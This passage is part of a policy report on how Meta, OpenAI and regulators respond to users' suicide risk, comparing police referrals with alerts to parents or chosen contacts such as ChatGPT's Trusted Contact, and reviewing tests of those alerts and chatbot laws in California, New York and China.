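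A platform's referral should pass this test if the company has applied its own standard properly, because "imminent risk" and "real and immediate risk" mean almost the same thing. But the handler will want details, and a caller from Meta may be in another country and know nothing about the person except a post. The caller can give the exact words, the time, any stated plan and perhaps a location, but not whether the person lives alone or has attempted suicide before. If the caller reports only that software flagged a worrying post, the referral could easily fail.

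If the police decline, the company has few good alternatives. It can ask for an ambulance, but it needs to give an address. NHS crisis teams serve particular areas, and a reviewer in another country is unlikely to know which team to ring or to have the medical details it would ask for. Mental health charities, including Mind, warned in 2023 that people could be left without any help if police withdrew before health services were ready. That danger seems greater when only an overseas company is seeking help for the person. There appear to be no published figures on how many referrals from platforms British police have accepted or refused.

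Even when officers go, the law in England and Wales limits what they can do. They can force their way into a home to save a life, but section 136 of the Mental Health Act, their emergency power to detain someone in a mental health crisis, does not apply inside a private home. An officer who found someone in the Ohio woman's position could try to persuade her to go to hospital or ask a mental health professional to come, but could not use section 136 to remove her.

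Uttar Pradesh has one office that receives every alert from Meta and finds the right local police station. A similar office in Britain, staffed by both police and the NHS, could trace the person, check whether a local mental health team already knew them, and decide who should go. Referrals that didn't meet the police threshold would then go to a nurse instead of being refused.

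## Telling a parent or chosen contact instead of the police

Supporters of a gentler approach want companies to contact a friend or relative before they contact the police, ideally someone the user chose in advance. A friend or relative usually knows where the user lives, what has gone wrong lately and how to talk to them. Police visits often depend on the family anyway, as the one in Firozabad did.

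AI chatbots strengthen the case for this approach, because some people tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her mother, Laura Reiley, knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought her job search was the cause. Rottenberg died by suicide. Even a one-line message that her daughter had talked about suicide would have given Reiley the information she most needed.

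Friends can report a frightening Facebook post, but they don't see private chats with a chatbot, so detection there depends entirely on software. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now uses software and human reviewers much as Meta does, but it alerts a parent or chosen contact instead of the police.

### OpenAI's policy on calling the police

In August 2025, ChatGPT gave users who told it about suicidal thoughts a helpline number and encouraged them to seek professional help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private.

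People who expect a police visit may stop confiding in the chatbot, and then neither the software nor anyone else would detect the danger. This is a better argument for not calling the police than privacy, which is not a complete justification because even doctors may break confidentiality to save a patient's life.

A month later, OpenAI began to alert parents who had linked accounts with their teenager. When software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case and contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification if there are signs of acute distress. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that this was better than staying silent. The company was also working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if someone's life was in imminent danger and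 staff could not reach a parent.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced the result of that work. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, mentions parents, trusted contacts and crisis services for people at risk of self-harm, but mentions the police only for violence against others. OpenAI's August 2025 rule of not normally reporting a user's suicide risk to the police therefore still seems to apply. However, its terms for trusted contacts allow it to share related information with the authorities when necessary to protect someone's safety.

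OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people. In June 2025 it banned the account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria.

### How Trusted Contact works

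On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began to offer adults a feature called Trusted Contact. A user with a personal account can name one other adult, such as a friend, relative or carer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the steps:

1. OpenAI sends the chosen person an invitation that explains the role. They have a week to accept, and the feature does not work until they do. If they decline or do not answer, the user can choose someone else.
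2. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk. If it finds them, ChatGPT shows the user a notice that OpenAI may alert the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
3. Trained staff review the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers think the risk may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. The message says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript and no details of the chat.

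The user and the contact can each end the arrangement at any time.

The user receives a notice, whereas a person referred to the police may find out only when officers arrive. OpenAI promises that if users see no notice, nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or alert their contact. Some people will respond to the notice by calling their contact, which may be the best possible outcome. Others may tell the chatbot that they were joking, or stop confiding in it.

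Leaving out the transcript protects the user, but a friend who learns only that suicide came up cannot tell whether to send a text or drive over immediately. OpenAI could let users decide in advance how much to share, such as whether their sister should be told about a specific plan.

Trusted Contact can still lead to a police visit, because OpenAI's sample message advises contacts to call the emergency services if they are worried about someone's immediate safety. But the contact makes that decision, and may know things that a reviewer at Meta usually would not, such as whether there is a gun in the house or how the user reacted to the police last time.

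Alerting a parent or chosen contact works least well when someone needs help within minutes. A review might take most of an hour, and the contact might then be asleep and not see the message. In Ghaziabad, police arrived within eight minutes of Meta's alert and found a young man already unconscious. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that users should not rely on it alone.

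It is also a little unclear which conversations trigger an alert. The launch announcement referred to self-harm in general, but the current help page refers only to suicide, so someone who injures themselves without wanting to die may not trigger one.

### Meta's alerts to parents

Meta alerts only parents who use its supervision tools. In February 2026, Instagram announced that it would notify a supervising parent in the app and by email, text or WhatsApp if a teenager tries several times within a short period to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Instagram already blocked such searches and showed helplines instead. According to RTÉ's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search suicide terms*, the company required more than one search because too many needless alerts would make them less useful. Broderick (2026) reported in *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide,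 self-harm searches* that by late October the alerts also covered searches on Facebook.

In July, Meta began alerting parents when teenagers mention self-harm to its chatbot, Meta AI. The company built a separate AI system to flag such references, even subtle ones. Staff review every flagged chat, and if they cannot tell what the teenager meant, they alert the parent. The parent does not see the exact message, according to The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026).

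| What sets off the alert | Who receives it | Human review first? |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager's conversation with ChatGPT | Linked parent | Yes |
| An adult's conversation with ChatGPT | Trusted contact | Yes |
| A teenager's conversation with Meta AI | Supervising parent | Yes |
| A teenager's repeated searches on Instagram or Facebook | Supervising parent | None announced |

A reviewer could add little to a search alert, because a few search terms do not show whether a teenager is in danger or writing an essay about suicide prevention. Chats give reviewers much more information. But Meta links its manual review to its continuing work on improving detection, so it may leave more to the software later.

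In July, Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggested imminent risk, as it already does for posts. It has announced no way for adults to name a friend to be alerted. OpenAI, by contrast, may alert a friend whom an adult has named, but does not normally tell the police.

### Whether people know about it

Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, said in OpenAI's announcement of its chosen-contact feature that naming someone in advance can make it easier to reach out while preserving the person's choice. His association helped OpenAI with the feature, so his assessment is not independent.

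Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the charity Now Matters Now, and her colleagues held focus groups with people in their peer support programme, who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants said it would help to choose a contact "while they were thinking clearly", Whiteside told NPR (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). She also tried setting up ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset.

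But people have to know that the feature exists. NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee used ChatGPT and had never seen a message about it, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account and saw no mention of it either. When Lim asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested that she might be thinking of a different app.

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice conversations, and that ChatGPT may suggest setting it up when someone types about suicidal thoughts and seems very distressed. This is a poor time to set it up because the friend has to accept first, so someone who sends an invitation in the middle of the night probably won't have a trusted contact until morning. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone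 before any emergency.

OpenAI reported "good adoption" of trusted contacts but gave NPR no numbers. It does release a count of its referrals to the police, which passed 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026). A count of trusted contacts should be just as easy to produce.

Uptake could easily matter more than the quality of the software. Take 1,000 invented users in serious danger, and suppose that the software flags 80% of them, reviewers pass on 90% of those, and half of the contacts respond in time:

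- If 5% of the users have a trusted contact, 18 people get help from one.
- If 40% have a trusted contact, 144 people do.

Even perfect software and reviewers would raise the first figure only to 25. Asking every new user to name a contact would probably do far more good than any improvement in detection. It could reach many people, since NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

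Alerts to parents have the same problem. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls do not help most families because people do not understand or use them. Shauna Pomerantz, who studies children and young people at Brock University in Canada, told The Canadian Press, in a report carried by CTV News, that teenagers are also very good at finding words that do not set off detection systems.

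### Whether parents get the alerts

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's parent alerts before and after OpenAI launched a new mode for teenagers in August 2026. In one test, described in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, staff created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's. They posed as four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from less than five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert, even though every conversation included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

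*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. The company says alerts take about three hours to start working after accounts are linked, and it added this to its help page after seeing the findings. Common Sense Media found from its records that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that, but it does not say how many. If only one or two had, OpenAI's explanation could account for most of the result. Even so, a parent who links accounts because they are worried about that same night would want to know about the delay.

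The longer tests avoid this problem. In the weeks before the August launch, staff sent 990 messages from one linked account, registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 541 of them called for a referral to crisis help. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious message. After the launch, staff sent 450 messages from another account, 251 of them serious by the same standard. The parent again received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating, each within an hour of the testing on that topic.

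OpenAI may have detected more of the 541 serious messages than its two alerts suggest, because one alert may be meant to cover a whole run of messages. A parent who received hundreds of alerts would soon ignore them. The three-day delay is harder to excuse. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says, but four alerts are too few to show this. Reviewers may also have realised that they were looking at a test, since few real 13-year-olds describe a dozen different conditions in a few weeks. A better test would link many accounts, use them for ordinary homework for a week, and then mention suicide once on each.

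Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a campaign group's test with simulated children, in which ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. Oregon sued OpenAI that same month for about $2 billion, accusing it of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026).

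An alert system that doesn't work may be worse than none if parents pay less attention because they think the company is watching. Common Sense Media says some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, but they show that a quick alert is technically possible.

John Ackerman, a clinical expert quoted by The Next Web, warned that Meta's alerts could become "lip service" unless they are easy to use and lead to real action. Meta and OpenAI give parents advice on how to start a conversation with their child, but neither has published evidence on whether parents use it or whether their children are safer afterwards.

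### When there is nobody safe to tell

Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. Someone who feels this way may refuse to name a contact to avoid causing more trouble. A clinician can talk a patient through that feeling and help them choose the right person. Lockman doubts a chatbot can do this, but she still sees the feature as another way to connect people with human support.

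The same feeling could lead someone to remove their contact during a bad week. OpenAI could delay removals by a day, but this would also keep in place a contact whom the user had good reason to drop, such as a violent former partner. Letting people remove a contact immediately is probably right, even though some of them will miss out on help as a result.

Some users have nobody to name as a contact. They may be the ones most likely to confide in a chatbot, but Trusted Contact gives them nothing beyond the helpline numbers that ChatGPT already offers. Police can visit a person who has no contact, though a visit carries risks. OpenAI could let these users name a crisis line instead, if the line agreed and had enough staff to call them.

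For teenagers, the hardest cases are when a parent is part of the danger. One of Common Sense Media's invented characters is a 14-year-old girl who lives with an abusive father, and in one of the test messages, the writer warns that contacting their father could put their life at risk. The parent accounts for these characters received no alerts, and a real girl in that position might have been safer without one.

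Leaving the transcript out of the alert does little to protect a teenager who is afraid of a violent parent, because a father who learns that his daughter has talked about suicide will want to know what she said about him. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says the parent is then told. That rule makes sense when a careful parent has a rebellious child, but not when the child is unsafe with the parent.

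Adults using Trusted Contact can avoid a dangerous relative by naming someone else. Teenagers cannot use it, and each can link to only one parent or guardian. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering letting teenagers choose an emergency contact "with parental oversight", which could still let an abusive parent veto the choice. A safer design would let reviewers hold back an alert when a conversation describes abuse and pass the case to people trained in child protection. Neither OpenAI's published rules on parent alerts nor Meta's announcement mentions such an exception.

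Meta quotes Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, as saying that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if their child may be at risk. Most teenagers in distress probably have a parent who would help. But Meta's reviewers alert the parent when a teenager's meaning is unclear, which is cautious only if the parent is safe to tell.

### What chatbot laws require

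California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Companies that offer one must have a procedure for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. They must publish the procedure, which has to include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. People harmed by a violation can sue.

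The California law does not require a company to have staff review conversations, alert a relative or call the police. A chatbot can meet its referral requirement by showing the 988 number at the right time. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires companies to try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

China's internet regulator proposed going much further in December 2025, in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. If a user clearly said they intended to attempt suicide, an employee would have to take over the conversation and quickly try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors and elderly users would have to provide that person's contact details when they registered.

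The Chinese draft would largely solve the problem of uptake for those two groups, because they would have to name someone in order to register. But it would remove the choice that Whiteside's focus groups valued, and a child with an abusive parent might have to name that parent. Having a person take over the chat is more promising, because that person could ask the user about plans and safety before deciding whom to tell. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has said its reviewers do this.

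None of these three sets of rules requires a company to call the police about a user's suicide risk. Canada was still debating its own safety requirements for chatbots in July 2026, according to CTV News.

From July 2027, California will also require companion chatbot companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These reports should give the public its first regular figures on how often the chatbots respond to signs of suicide risk, but they will not show whether users called the service.
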